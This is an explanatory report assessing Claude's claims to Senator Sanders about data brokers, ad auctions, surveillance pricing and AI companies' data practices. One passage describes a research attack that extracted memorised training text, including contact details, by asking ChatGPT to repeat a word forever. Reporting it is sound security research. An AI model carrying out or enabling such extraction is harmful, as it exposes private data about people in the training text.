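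A much longer list came to light in 2023. The privacy researcher Wolfie Christl found a file of 650,000 segments on the website of Xandr, an ad platform owned by Microsoft, and shared it with reporters. According to The Markup's *From "Heavy Purchasers" of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression-Prone* (2023), the segments came from 93 suppliers, and companies owned by Oracle supplied more than a third. Many were dull, like "Dunkin Donuts Visitors" and Subaru owners. Others concerned illnesses, medicines, religions and moods. An advertiser could look for heavy buyers of pregnancy tests, people with a "propensity" for depression, or people who felt they "get a raw deal out of life".

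The figure of 650,000 counts the labels in a catalogue, not the facts known about any one person. Cracked Labs' *The Xandr File*, Christl's page about the discovery, explains that most segments are lists of digital IDs and that the file describes the lists without containing them. Some entries were keywords for keeping ads away from certain web pages and didn't describe people. Others had expired or served a single campaign. The file dated from May 2021, and Microsoft took it down after The Markup asked about it.

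More recent lists look similar. In February 2025 *Wired* reported that advertisers could use Google's ad-buying service to reach segments that included people with chronic illnesses and government employees who made decisions about national security. Google said, however, that its policies ban segments based on health or employment.

These labels are good evidence for Claude's word "detailed", but they don't show that the people in a segment belong there. Paul Bowers, a reader of The Markup, asked the supermarket chain Food Lion for his data and found his household under "Tough Times". Experian, the credit bureau that created the label, had once described this group as older, lower-income single people, typically in inner-city apartments. Bowers was married and said he and his wife did "pretty well". He suspected that the store's location in a poorer area had contributed to the label.

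Brokers also have a reason to put people in too many segments, because each segment is another chance to sell their data. Arielle Garcia, a former privacy chief at an advertising company, told The Record that she had seen the same person on lists of likely Republican and likely Democratic donors. When Garcia requested her own data, a large broker had listed her as a Southeast Asian single mother of two, although she is married, has no children and has no Asian ancestry.

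### How often the labels are right

Anecdotes like these can't show how common the mistakes are. For that, researchers need a group of people whose true characteristics they know. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield used Pureprofile, a panel of people who answer surveys, and connected the panel members' cookies to the labels that brokers had given them. Across their tests they looked at 19 brokers and more than 90 segments. The results for each label, averaged across brokers, were:

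| Broker's label | Share of labelled people who fit | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 42% | 50% |
| Male, aged 25–54 | 24% | 27% |
| Aged 18–24 | 11% | 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 26% | 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32% | 18% |
| Interested in travel | 73% | 56% |
| Interested in sports | 87% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82% | 48% |

The result for men is strikingly low, but the chance figure comes from the general population. If the panel had more women than men, a random selection from it would also have been less than 50% men. Brokers' accuracy on this label ranged from 26% to 63%. It was lower in households with children (37%) than in those without (51%), probably because families share devices. The interest labels look much more accurate partly because they are broad. Someone counted as interested in sports if they played or followed any sport, went to a sports event or wanted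 to read about sports.

In a separate test in Australia in 2016, the researchers asked six ad-buying platforms to show a charity's ads to men aged 25 to 54. On average, 59% of the ads reached that group, compared with about 27% by chance. The platforms could choose the websites and data sources and adjust the campaign as it ran. So an advertiser can get useful results even when much of the data is poor.

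Rarer groups are harder to find. In a 2023 paper, Neumann and colleagues bought five American segments that supposedly consisted of people who make decisions about their company's IT purchases. They surveyed 1,249 people from the segments and 600 other visitors to the same group of websites and apps. Some responsibility for IT purchases was reported by 16% of the other visitors and by 9% to 18% of the people in each segment, so an advertiser would have done about as well without buying the data.

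Two of the five brokers had supplied lists of names, so the researchers could look people up on LinkedIn. They found about two thirds of a sample at the listed company, but the job title was right for only 16% or 17%. Some LinkedIn pages may have been out of date, but that can't explain all of such a high error rate.

People with higher incomes or homes in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and more likely to have an accurate one, according to *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), which drew on five field tests and 15 brokers. Race, gender and type of job often mattered too, though Sapiezynski (2024), one of the researchers, noted that this varied by country. A poorer person may therefore have more to fear from an inaccurate profile than from one that reveals too much.

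The newest figures come from Truthset, which compares data from 22 providers with a panel of 1.4 million people. Digiday reported an average error rate of 55% across 25 demographic categories. According to PPC Land, the data were right 61% of the time about gender, 41% about whether a household had children, and 13% about age. The gender figure is not evidence of progress since 2019, because the samples and methods differ. Neumann told The Record in 2024 that the quality of many brokers' profiles had not improved in eight years.

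Truthset also multiplied its accuracy rates together and estimated that only three cents of every advertising dollar reach the intended audience when an advertiser starts from an IP address. That estimate is too pessimistic because it treats every wrong match as a miss, but an ad for women's shoes that goes to the wrong house still has a good chance of reaching a woman. Brokers also cite Truthset's tests when the results suit them. Experian's marketing page *How accurate third-party data leads the way for advertisers* cites Truthset's checks as proof that its data are among the most accurate available.

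None of these studies tested the most sensitive labels in the Xandr file, such as particular illnesses. For rare traits like these, most of the people flagged by even a very good model don't have the trait. For example, if 200 of 10,000 people have an illness, a model with 90% sensitivity flags 180 of them. If it also has 90% specificity, it correctly leaves out 90% of the 9,800 people without the illness and wrongly flags the other 980. Of the 1,160 people flagged, about 16% are ill.

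A seller could truthfully call this model 90% accurate, since it is right about 9,000 of the 10,000 people, but a model that flagged nobody would be right about 9,800. The list of flagged people is still valuable to a drug company, because they are almost eight times as likely to be ill as people picked at random, and showing an ad to a healthy person costs very little. An insurer that used the list to judge individuals would be wrong about five in six of the people on it. Abbott, at Acxiom, said he was much more worried about mistakes in health and financial decisions than about mistakes in advertising.

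The parts of a profile that record events, such as purchases and locations, are far more reliable than the parts a model infers, such as age, income or illness. Supermarket receipts are rarely wrong, and The Record reports one ad-fraud researcher's view that location data can be "scarily accurate". These records mislead mainly when a company attaches them to the wrong person. An inference can be wrong even when all the data has been matched to the right person.

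### What "AI" means here

The models that score people for segments are mostly older kinds of machine learning, which take in columns of numbers, such as visits and purchases, and output a probability. Companies were using them long before chatbots existed. People who watched Claude talk about "AI systems" may have imagined a chatbot reading their browsing history and writing a description of them, but most profiling probably doesn't work that way. Experian lists "predictive models" among its "AI-powered capabilities", so Claude's wording matches the industry's, but the industry has good commercial reasons to call old methods AI.

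Language models can nevertheless infer a great deal from text. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave several models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to guess traits including age, sex, income and place of residence. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got about 85% right on its first guess. One comment mentioned waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual traffic maneuver that suggests the writer lives in Melbourne. The researchers scored the guesses against the answers of people who had read the same comments with the help of search engines. The test therefore covered traits that a careful human could work out, and it is little guide to how well models can profile users who leave no clues.

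Later studies used less obvious data. In 2025, Baiyu Chen and colleagues gave language models only the ads that 891 people had been shown, more than 435,000 in total. The models predicted traits such as education, employment and party preference better than estimates based on census data did. Ad platforms choose ads partly based on a person's profile, so the ads reveal part of that profile.

Language models can also do identity resolution from writing alone, without an email address or a cookie. In February 2026 Simon Lermen and colleagues tested this by having models match people across sets of online accounts. In the best result, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none. One test used people who had publicly linked their Hacker News and LinkedIn accounts. The researchers removed the links first, but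 such people may still be easier to identify than those who try to stay anonymous.

It is hard to find public evidence that data brokers use language models to infer traits about people. They may do so without disclosing it, since they treat their methods as trade secrets. But their data are mostly tables of purchases, places and page visits, and an older model can score 250 million people from a table at very little cost. Brokers advertise language-model tools for other tasks. In 2025, LiveRamp, a large identity resolution company, introduced one that takes a marketer's description of an audience in ordinary words and assembles that audience from existing data.

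Ad platforms have gone further in adapting the technology. In November 2025 Meta described a system called GEM, which uses methods from large language models to predict which ads a person will respond to. It learns from long sequences of what people have seen and done, without first having to classify them as a "Tough Times" household or as likely to move.

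## How do profiles make money, and do they change prices?

Claude was largely right to answer "Money, Senator." Companies collect personal data for several reasons, but advertising is the biggest business that uses profiles, and profiles help determine which ads a person sees. The evidence that profiles also decide prices is much weaker. Some companies have charged people different prices because of their age or location, and others sell tools that could take far more into account. Nobody has reliable figures on how many American businesses set prices this way.

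### Who earns the money

Data brokers, ad platforms and retailers can earn money from the same fact in different ways. Suppose a moving company wants to reach Dana, whom a broker has labelled "likely to move house". The broker can license its list of people with that label to the moving company, often for a small fee per thousand ads shown. Meta or Google would keep its data and charge the moving company to show ads to likely movers. A retailer can both sell data and show ads. Consumer Reports found that Kroger sells data about its shoppers to other companies for advertising, besides running targeted ads for brands, as Smalley (2026) noted in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*.

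Google took in about $295 billion from advertising in 2025, nearly three quarters of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. Meta took in about $196 billion, or 98% of its revenue. But only part of this money depends on profiles. Google earns about three quarters of its advertising revenue from search and related services, where what people have just typed is usually the best clue to what they want. Someone who searches for "movers near me" is a better prospect for a moving company than almost anyone in a broker's segment.

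Meta relies more on profiles because people scrolling through Instagram haven't asked for anything. In 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission for tracking, and many people refused. Meta's finance chief estimated that this would cost the company about $10 billion in 2022, less than a tenth of its annual revenue. Meta had campaigned against the change and had a reason to make the cost look large. But the estimate covers only the data Meta got from elsewhere, since it could still use everything people did inside its own apps. Social media companies also profit from profiles indirectly, because a feed that matches people's interests keeps them scrolling longer, which leaves more room for ads.

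Estimates of data brokers' revenue are much less reliable. Grand View Research, a market research firm, put the industry's worldwide revenue at about $278 billion in 2024, almost as much as Google earns from ads. That figure is hard to believe if "data broker" means a company that trades in personal profiles. Experian, Equifax and TransUnion, the three big American credit bureaus, had combined revenue of about $17 billion, much of it from credit reports. Market research firms rarely explain such totals in public, and the totals may include financial and business data that has little to do with consumers.

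The FTC's 2014 report gives a much lower figure. The nine brokers it studied earned about $426 million in 2012 from the products it examined. That number came from the companies themselves, but it is old and leaves out most of the industry. Many brokers are private and publish no accounts, so regulators would have to ask them for their revenue to get a better total.

### An auction for one ad

Real-time bidding is an automated auction for one ad space, held while a web page loads. Suppose Dana opens an article on a recipe site, and the page has space for one ad. The site's code contacts an ad exchange, a company that runs these auctions. The exchange prepares a bid request, a short message that describes the space and the person who will see it.

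The industry's standard format for bid requests has fields for the page address, ad size, device type, IP address and location. It also has fields for an ID number, such as one from a cookie, and for segments the person belongs to. A bid request doesn't normally include a name, and many requests leave some fields blank.

The exchange sends the request to many bidding companies at once, and each has about a tenth of a second to answer for its advertisers. A bidder that recognizes Dana's ID can look her up in its own records or in segments licensed from brokers. It finds her under "likely to move house", and a computer model estimates how likely she is to click the moving company's ad.

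Suppose a click is worth $5 to the moving company, and an average reader has a 0.1% chance of clicking. A thousand views would bring one click, so each view would be worth half a cent. If likely movers such as Dana have a 0.4% chance of clicking, each of their views would be worth two cents. The bidder can therefore offer up to two cents to show Dana the ad, four times as much as for an average reader.

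The label adds $15 per thousand views only if the segment is accurate. If half the people in it have no plans to move and click no more often than strangers, the average chance of a click falls to 0.25%, and a thousand views are worth $12.50. The label then adds $7.50, so it is still worth buying at $2 per thousand views, but not at $10. A broker can therefore make money from a label that is wrong about half the people it describes.

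The highest bidder wins, and its ad appears above Dana's recipe. Most exchanges charge the winner the amount it bid, so bidders usually offer a little less than they think the view is worth. The losing bidders also receive the request, which may show which page Dana's laptop was loading and roughly where it was. Exchanges generally forbid bidders to keep this information for other purposes, but they cannot easily check what happens on another company's servers. The FTC's case against Mobilewalla concerned this kind of collection.

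In 2022 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties estimated that these auctions expose the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day. It also reported that Google let 4,698 companies receive such data about people in the United States. The council campaigns against real-time bidding, but it based the estimate on industry data and left out Facebook's and Amazon's advertising systems.

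The auction also shows why "decide" is too strong a word for what profiles do. If the moving company has spent its budget for the day, Dana won't see its ad, however well her profile fits. A cookware brand with no profile of her might also outbid it just because she is reading a recipe.

### How much tracking is worth

The numbers in Dana's auction are invented. Estimates of what tracking is worth in real ad sales vary widely. In 2019 Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti studied sales at a large American media company. When a user's cookie was available, the company earned about 4% more per ad, an increase of $0.00008. The same year, Google turned off third-party cookies for a random group of users and reported that 500 large publishers earned 52% less from those users on average.

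Some of this gap comes from how researchers make the comparison. René Laub, Klaus Miller and Bernd Skiera examined 42 million ad views across 111 publishers. Prices were about 60% lower when user tracking was unavailable, but the views without tracking also involved different users, advertisers and sites. After the researchers adjusted for those differences, prices were 18% lower without tracking.

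Google's random selection avoids that problem but creates another. Most people still had cookies, so advertisers could shift their money to them and away from the few who didn't. If everyone's cookies disappeared at once, advertisers couldn't do this, and publishers would probably lose less. Google also had an interest in showing that cookies matter. In a later experiment on Chrome users, the economists Zhengrong Gu, Garrett Johnson and Shunto Kobayashi found that publishers earned about 29% less per ad without cookies. That is probably the best single estimate for websites, though most users still had cookies then too.

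Advertisers also benefit. Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues studied campaigns by many advertisers on Meta, with the company's help, and tested what happened when Meta couldn't use data from other websites and apps to choose the audience. The typical cost of gaining one more customer rose from about $44 to about $60. The study counted only customers who bought because of the ads. Counting all clicks or sales can make tracking look more effective than it is, because a good profile also picks out people who would have bought the product anyway.

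These results suggest that tracking makes advertising more profitable, but a large part of the business would survive without it. Newspapers and television channels sold ads for decades while knowing very little about individual readers and viewers.

### Uses other than advertising

Companies also need some of the same data for purposes other than advertising. A bank that sees a card used in Ohio and then in Portugal an hour later has good reason to block the second payment. Websites record IP addresses partly to detect one computer trying thousands of passwords. A map app can't give directions without a location, and a shop needs a record of a sale in case the customer returns the item.

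Some brokers specialize in this work. The nine brokers the FTC studied earned $426 million in 2012, including about $178 million from products for confirming identities and detecting fraud, nearly as much as the $196 million from marketing. Selling fraud checks also makes a profit, so "fundamentally about profit" still fits, but that phrase fits almost anything a company does. Judging a particular company is hard because data it collects for one purpose can later serve another. For example, a shop can use the same receipt for a refund and for an advertising segment.

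### Why two people may see different prices

Dynamic pricing, such as higher ride-hailing fares in a rainstorm, charges everyone who buys at the same moment the same price, as ABA Antitrust Source's *When Pricing Gets Personal* explains. Surveillance pricing uses data about each person, so two people buying at the same moment can get different prices.

Two people can also see different prices because of a random price test. A shop shows one randomly chosen group a price of $4 and another group $4.50, then checks how many people in each group buy. The shop needs no personal data for this. So a reporter who finds two shoppers with different prices still has to show that something about the shoppers explains the difference before calling it surveillance pricing.

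Surveillance pricing can be hard to recognize because it often takes the form of a discount. The Consumer Federation of America's *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (2026) describes a shop that raises its price for everyone and then gives people different discounts. Suppose coffee used to cost $10. The shop now charges $12 and sends a $3 coupon to shoppers who often compare prices. Dana and her neighbor both see $12 on the shelf, but her neighbor gets the coupon and pays $9, while Dana, who never compares prices, pays $12.

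A company can also keep every price the same and change which products people see first. *Your Data, Their Profit*, Owens's (2026) testimony to a Senate subcommittee, gives the example of Orbitz. The travel site found that Mac users tended to spend more on hotels, and it began showing them different and often more expensive options. A Mac user could still book the cheap hotel for the same price as anyone else, but had to look further down the page for it.

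### The FTC's study of pricing tools

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies to explain the pricing tools they sell to other businesses. FTC (2025) reports the agency staff's first findings, based on documents from six of them: Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey, and the software companies Revionics, Bloomreach and PROS. Together the six had at least 250 clients, including grocery stores, clothing retailers and online casinos.

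Some tools recommended one price for a whole group of stores, while others used detailed data on individuals, including their past purchases, their mouse movements and how much of a video they watched. In one of the staff's examples, a pharmacy sends discount codes to occasional buyers but not to regular customers, who are likely to buy the product anyway. Another example resembles Claude's remark about pausing on a web page. A betting site detects that a visitor is lingering on its homepage and, without changing any price, shows a pop-up about popular sporting events to keep them there.

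*Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025), by the law firm BCLP, pointed out that all these examples were hypothetical. The staff did not report how many of the 250 clients set prices for individuals, and some of the suppliers denied that their tools were meant for that. Several suppliers claimed that their tools increased revenue by 2% to 5%, but they had a commercial interest in saying so.

Other people then described the findings in stronger terms. Lina Khan, the FTC's chair at the time, said in the agency's press release that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set tailored prices. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote that the study confirmed that surveillance pricing is widespread. The staff's paper supports the narrower conclusion that such tools are on the market and that many businesses buy from the companies that make them. Khan's successor, Andrew Ferguson, said that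 the report was rushed and that the FTC should have asked retailers directly, according to ABC News' *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data* (2026). In August 2026 the FTC wrote that the extent of personalized pricing, its term for the practice, is "not well understood".

### The Instacart tests

The best-known evidence of people seeing different prices at the same moment concerns Instacart, which Aiello mentioned in connection with Claude's claim. In September 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups asked volunteers to fill identical online baskets at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests, covering three Safeway stores and two Target stores in four cities. The volunteers chose 18 to 20 items for pickup, so that delivery costs couldn't affect the prices, and sent in screenshots. Of the 437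 volunteers, 193 supplied records complete enough to analyze.

Instacart showed more than one price for 74% of the items. Among those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the biggest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Differences for whole baskets were smaller, about 7% on average, because a shopper who got a high price for one item might get a low price for another. In Seattle the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

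The researchers then checked whether the shoppers' age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart explained what they would have paid. They found only small differences, which could easily have been due to chance. With 193 people spread over five tests, they might have missed a weak effect, and they had no records of the shoppers' browsing or of what they bought elsewhere. But the results fit Instacart's account that it put customers into test groups at random and used no personal data to set item prices. The tests are good evidence that online shops can charge people different prices without their noticing, but they don't support Claude's claim that profiles decide those prices.

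Instacart's denial did not cover discounts. The company told the researchers that food and household brands advertising on its platform may use data on shoppers' behavior when they offer discounts. Instacart's own marketing described offers aimed at new customers, or at people who live near a competing store. Personal data could therefore affect what someone paid after a discount, even if it didn't affect the listed price. The researchers also found that everyone at one Safeway saw ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, so some people seemed to be getting a better deal than others.

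Instacart and the researchers also disagreed about the cost to families. Groundwork Collaborative estimated it at about $1,200 a year by multiplying the 7% difference by the $17,424 that Instacart says a household of four spends annually on groceries. That is roughly how much more a family would spend if it always got the most expensive basket instead of the cheapest. Instacart objected that its tests were short and random. If so, most families would have had a mix of high and low prices, and the difference over a year would have been much smaller.

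Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025. It said that families shopping for the same items at the same store and time would now see the same prices, though a retailer could still charge different prices at different stores. A week earlier, the FTC had sent the company a formal demand for information about its pricing, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Amazon faced a similar situation in 2000, when customers discovered that it was charging them different prices for the same DVDs. Amazon said the prices were random, and it refunded thousands of people.

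### Cases that involve personal data

Better evidence for Claude's claim comes from a few cases in which companies did use facts about their customers. The clearest is Tinder, which charged people over 30 more than younger people for a premium subscription. Owens cites a 2022 investigation by Consumers International and the Mozilla Foundation that documented this. But Tinder didn't need a broker or a detailed profile to find out its customers' ages.

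Most of the other well-known cases involve location. In 2022 Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit by several California district attorneys over its app, which showed different prices depending on whether a customer was at a store. Last year a San Francisco news site changed its browser's apparent location and found large differences in New York hotel prices. Owens reports that one room cost more than $800 a night for someone browsing from San Francisco and $318 for someone in Kansas City. The site tested locations rather than individuals, so the result shows that a person's city could affect the price, but not that their shopping history did.

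Prices based on location can also affect ethnic groups unequally, even if the company setting them never considers anyone's ethnicity. In 2015 ProPublica reported that the Princeton Review charged more for test preparation in some ZIP codes, and that Asian customers were nearly twice as likely to get a higher price. The company said that it based its prices on local costs and competition.

One of the most widely repeated stories, that ride-hailing apps charge people more when their phone battery is low, is also the least certain. New York City's council cited a whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company who said its app did this. Owens described similar allegations against Uber, which has denied using battery level in this way. Fares also change by the minute with traffic and demand, so two riders comparing their phones can't easily tell why one fare is higher.

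Owens heads Groundwork Collaborative, which wants Congress to ban surveillance pricing, and her testimony collects the strongest examples she could find. Many are several years old, which may mean that the practice is rare or that companies have become better at hiding it. Outsiders who see a price usually can't see the data behind it.

In October 2026 the FTC tried to get past that problem by ordering nine companies to explain how they set prices. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) lists them as Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. The FTC also asked some of them how they set pay for drivers and delivery workers. Each company has 45 days to answer after receiving its order, so the first answers are not due until mid-December. Delta said it has never used or tested fares that target individuals with offers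 based on personal data. JetBlue and Walmart also denied using personal information to set prices.

### Who gains and who loses

In a field experiment published in 2023, the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalized prices on new customers of ZipRecruiter, a site where businesses advertise jobs. They first showed customers random prices to learn how many would sign up at each one. A model then used what customers had entered when they registered to estimate the most profitable price for each customer. These prices raised expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price for everyone.

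More than 60% of customers would have paid less under the personalized prices, because the model estimated that they would only buy at a lower price. Customers as a group would still have lost, because the rest would have paid enough extra to outweigh those savings. ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses that had answered questions about themselves, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a shop could do with a broker's guesses about Dana.

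Competition also limits what a company can charge, because a shopper who gets a high price can go elsewhere. The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) reviews the limited research and concludes that personalized pricing probably increases profits, while some consumers gain and others lose. It adds that consumers become less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated.

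Inaccurate profiles are also a bigger problem for pricing than for advertising. Quoting too high a price can lose a sale, and customers who find out they paid too much may not come back. These risks may help explain why companies use profiles much more openly to choose ads than to set prices.

### What pricing laws require

No federal law bans surveillance pricing in general, but several states and cities have acted. New York State began with a disclosure law, which took effect in November 2025. With some exceptions, a business that automatically sets a price using personal data must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". A shopper who sees this message still doesn't know which data the business used, or whether the data raised or lowered the price.

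In April 2026 Maryland became the first state to pass a ban, according to Steptoe's *I Always Feel Like Somebody's Watching Me*, a law firm's summary. Others followed during the year:

| Where | Measure | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Disclosure | In effect |
| Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey | Ban | Passed into law |
| Seattle | Ban | Signed in October |
| New York City | Ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Passed by the council on 12 November, 44 votes to 5 |
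| New York State | Ban | Passed by the legislature in June, but not signed by the governor |

Legislators in at least 30 states considered bills on pricing in 2026, including some on other uses of algorithms. Shoppers have also brought a growing number of class actions over prices based on their data, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing*.

Discounts are the hardest part of these laws to write. New York City's bill allows "bona fide" discounts and rewards that are legitimate and transparent, such as loyalty programs and lower prices for students or veterans. A California bill that Consumer Reports (2026) co-sponsored would also have exempted openly offered discounts, even ones based on personal data. Without such exceptions, a ban could end offers that many people like. But a shop can produce much the same result as surveillance pricing by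 raising its usual price and sending coupons to selected customers, so a ban's effect depends heavily on how strictly officials interpret "transparent".

The FTC's proposed policy of August 2026 relies on disclosure. The agency says Congress hasn't given it the power to ban personalized pricing outright, but it can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Where people reasonably expect everyone to get the same price, such as in a supermarket, a business would have to tell them that the price is personalized, on what basis, and with which types of data. The FTC recognizes that insurers and lenders have to consider each customer's risk. The public had until 21 November to comment. A final version would only explain how the FTC intends to enforce existing law, and the agency would still have to prove each case.

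## Does Claude's description fit AI companies?

Claude's description fits some AI companies much better than others. Claude told Sanders that people "really can't" trust companies whose "entire business model depends on extracting value from your personal data". That description is nearly true of Meta and fits much of Google's business. OpenAI earns most of its money from paying customers but has started selling ads. Anthropic sells no ads, so Claude misdescribed the business of the company that made it. An AI company that sells no ads can still collect sensitive data or fail to protect it.

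### The objection about mixing industries

In the best-known objection to Claude's answers, Mike Masnick asked in Techdirt who Claude meant when it said that "they" feed people's data into AI systems. Sanders had asked about AI, but data brokers and ad platforms do most of the tracking of people's browsing, location and purchases. Masnick wrote that Anthropic doesn't build advertising profiles and had just run Super Bowl commercials mocking AI companies that do.

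Masnick was mainly worried that laws written for data brokers, ad platforms and AI developers all at once would address none of them. A law aimed at data brokers has to restrict the collection and sale of data, but a ban on sales would barely affect ad platforms, which keep their data. Training a language model on people's conversations raises different questions, such as whether the developer needs their consent.

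A reader called Arianity replied in the comments that a comprehensive privacy law could cover everyone without sorting companies into types. Arianity added that Techdirt doesn't usually distinguish between them either when it discusses such laws. The European Union's data protection law already applies to almost any organization that handles personal data.

A general law still has to work for very different technologies. A right to correct false information is easy to apply to a row in a data broker's database. But Anthropic warns that it may not always be able to correct its models' output about a person, because the models are technically complex.

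Some companies also belong to more than one of Masnick's groups. Meta, for example, now uses data from its chatbot to choose ads, so a law that covered only chatbots or only advertising could miss the connection between them. Masnick accepted that the big AI companies are building increasingly detailed profiles from chatbot conversations. He was right that Claude's answer mixed up different industries, but that is a weak reason to oppose a broad privacy law.

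### How the four companies earn money

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Its IPO filing shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026). The money came from subscriptions and metered use, where customers pay for how much work the model does. The filing lists no advertising and no product that sells access to an audience.

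Customers who paid more than $100,000 supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research site Sacra. Hardly anyone pays that much for personal conversations, so most of the revenue must come from businesses. A company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in a filing like this, so it is better evidence than a privacy page.

Anthropic has also promised to keep ads out of Claude. *Claude is a space to think*, which the company published in February 2026, ruled out "sponsored" links next to conversations. Anthropic repeated in July that Claude "remains ad-free" and still ruled out ads in late November, according to Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad*. That article suggested that the stock market listing and Anthropic's large financial commitments could test the promise. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and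 Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing power. Analysts at the consultancy Forrester think Claude's ad-free status is probably temporary. Anthropic could change its mind without breaking any contract with its users.

Anthropic, too, has ties to the advertising industry. Google and Amazon, two of the world's biggest sellers of ads, own stakes in it and resell its models. Anthropic says its models have helped many customers in advertising. A marketing company can therefore use Claude, even though people who chat with Claude see no ads.

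OpenAI, by contrast, was starting to make money the way ad platforms do. On 9 February 2026 it began testing ads in ChatGPT with American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It said it would match ads to the subject of the conversation and could also use a person's earlier chats and their reactions to previous ads. It also said that advertisers would see total views and clicks but no conversations, and that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers.

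Free users can avoid the ads by accepting fewer messages a day, an option TechRadar tested in *ChatGPT will let you ditch ads for free*. Most people may not bother. In a poll of 409 people described in Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83% said they would keep using free chatbots and similar services that showed ads. Forrester expected only 6% to move to a paid plan. Every answer costs OpenAI money, so the company has a strong reason to earn something from people who won't pay.

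Meta has used people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose posts and ads since 16 December 2025. If Dana asks Meta AI how to pack wine glasses, Meta can take the question as a sign that she is about to move and show her the moving company's ad on Instagram. Meta said it would not choose ads based on conversations about certain sensitive subjects, including health, religion and politics. Users can adjust their ad settings, but they can keep their chats out of the system entirely only by not using Meta AI. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from ads, so Claude's phrase "entire business model" is close to accurate for Meta.

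Google is somewhere in between. It earns most of its money from advertising and places ads in the AI-written answers on its search pages. It also sells subscriptions to its Gemini chatbot and charges businesses to use its models. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Google had no plans to put ads in the Gemini app.

| Company | Main source of revenue | Advertising and AI chats |
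|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Metered use and subscriptions | No ads in Claude |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and metered use | Ads on ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans since February 2026 |
| Google | Advertising | Ads in AI search answers; no plans for ads in the Gemini app as of January 2026 |
| Meta | Advertising | Meta AI chats help choose ads since December 2025 |

Even for Meta, Claude's conclusion about trust doesn't follow from the business model alone. An ad platform has a commercial reason to guard its data, because the data makes its ads valuable. A subscription company may want to keep chats for years to improve its product.

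### What AI developers collect

AI developers collect three main kinds of data: text for training their models, users' chats, and information about accounts and devices.

Most training text comes from people who have never dealt with the developer. Anthropic's web crawler, ClaudeBot, copies pages that anyone can read without a password and skips sites that disallow crawling. The company also buys some datasets and gets others through agreements with businesses. It says it doesn't seek information about particular people, but that the data inevitably includes names, contact details and facts about people's jobs. It also says it doesn't use this material to build profiles of people or to sell them anything.

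A model mostly learns general patterns from its training text, so training doesn't produce a searchable file on each person. But models memorize some passages, especially ones that appear many times. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print text from its training data. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 passages, some with people's contact details. Anthropic says it removes some repeated text before training, which makes memorization less likely.

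Chats can be much more revealing than browsing records. A data broker that sees someone reading about divorce has to guess whether the person is getting one, while a chatbot user may explain the whole situation and upload the lawyer's letter. ChatGPT and Claude can also keep a "memory", a set of notes about the user from earlier conversations, so users don't have to repeat themselves. These notes amount to a profile, but users can read them and turn the feature off. That gives them more control than most people have over a broker's profile.

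The third kind of data resembles what most websites collect. Anthropic's policy covers names, email addresses, payment details, device types and IP addresses, which give a rough location. It also covers "browsing history, search, information about the links you click" and the pages a person views. This sounds much like the list Claude gave Sanders, but the policy describes what people do on Anthropic's own services, whereas an advertising tracker can follow someone across newspaper, shopping and recipe sites.

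### What Anthropic does with chats

Until 2025, Anthropic trained its models on consumers' chats only in limited cases. An old version of its *Privacy Policy* listed three: the user had explicitly agreed, had reported the material to Anthropic, or had written something that Anthropic's safety systems flagged.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on chats from consumers who didn't opt out. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* shows that the change was due on 28 September and later moved to 8 October. The change covers Free, Pro and Max users, including when they use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

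Anthropic describes the setting there as a choice, saying it may use chats "if you choose to allow us to". The policy says Anthropic may use them "unless you opt out". *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described this as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Existing users saw a notice with a large "Accept" button and, below it in smaller type, a training switch already set to "on". They could turn it off, but those who clicked quickly through the notice agreed to training.

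How long Anthropic keeps a chat depends on that setting and on what the person wrote. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives these limits for consumers:

| Data | How long Anthropic may keep it |
|---|---|
| A chat the user deletes | Up to 30 days on its servers |
| Chats from users who allow training | Up to 5 years in its training systems, with identifying details removed |
| Feedback, such as a thumbs-up | 5 years |
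| Chats flagged as breaking its rules | Up to 2 years |
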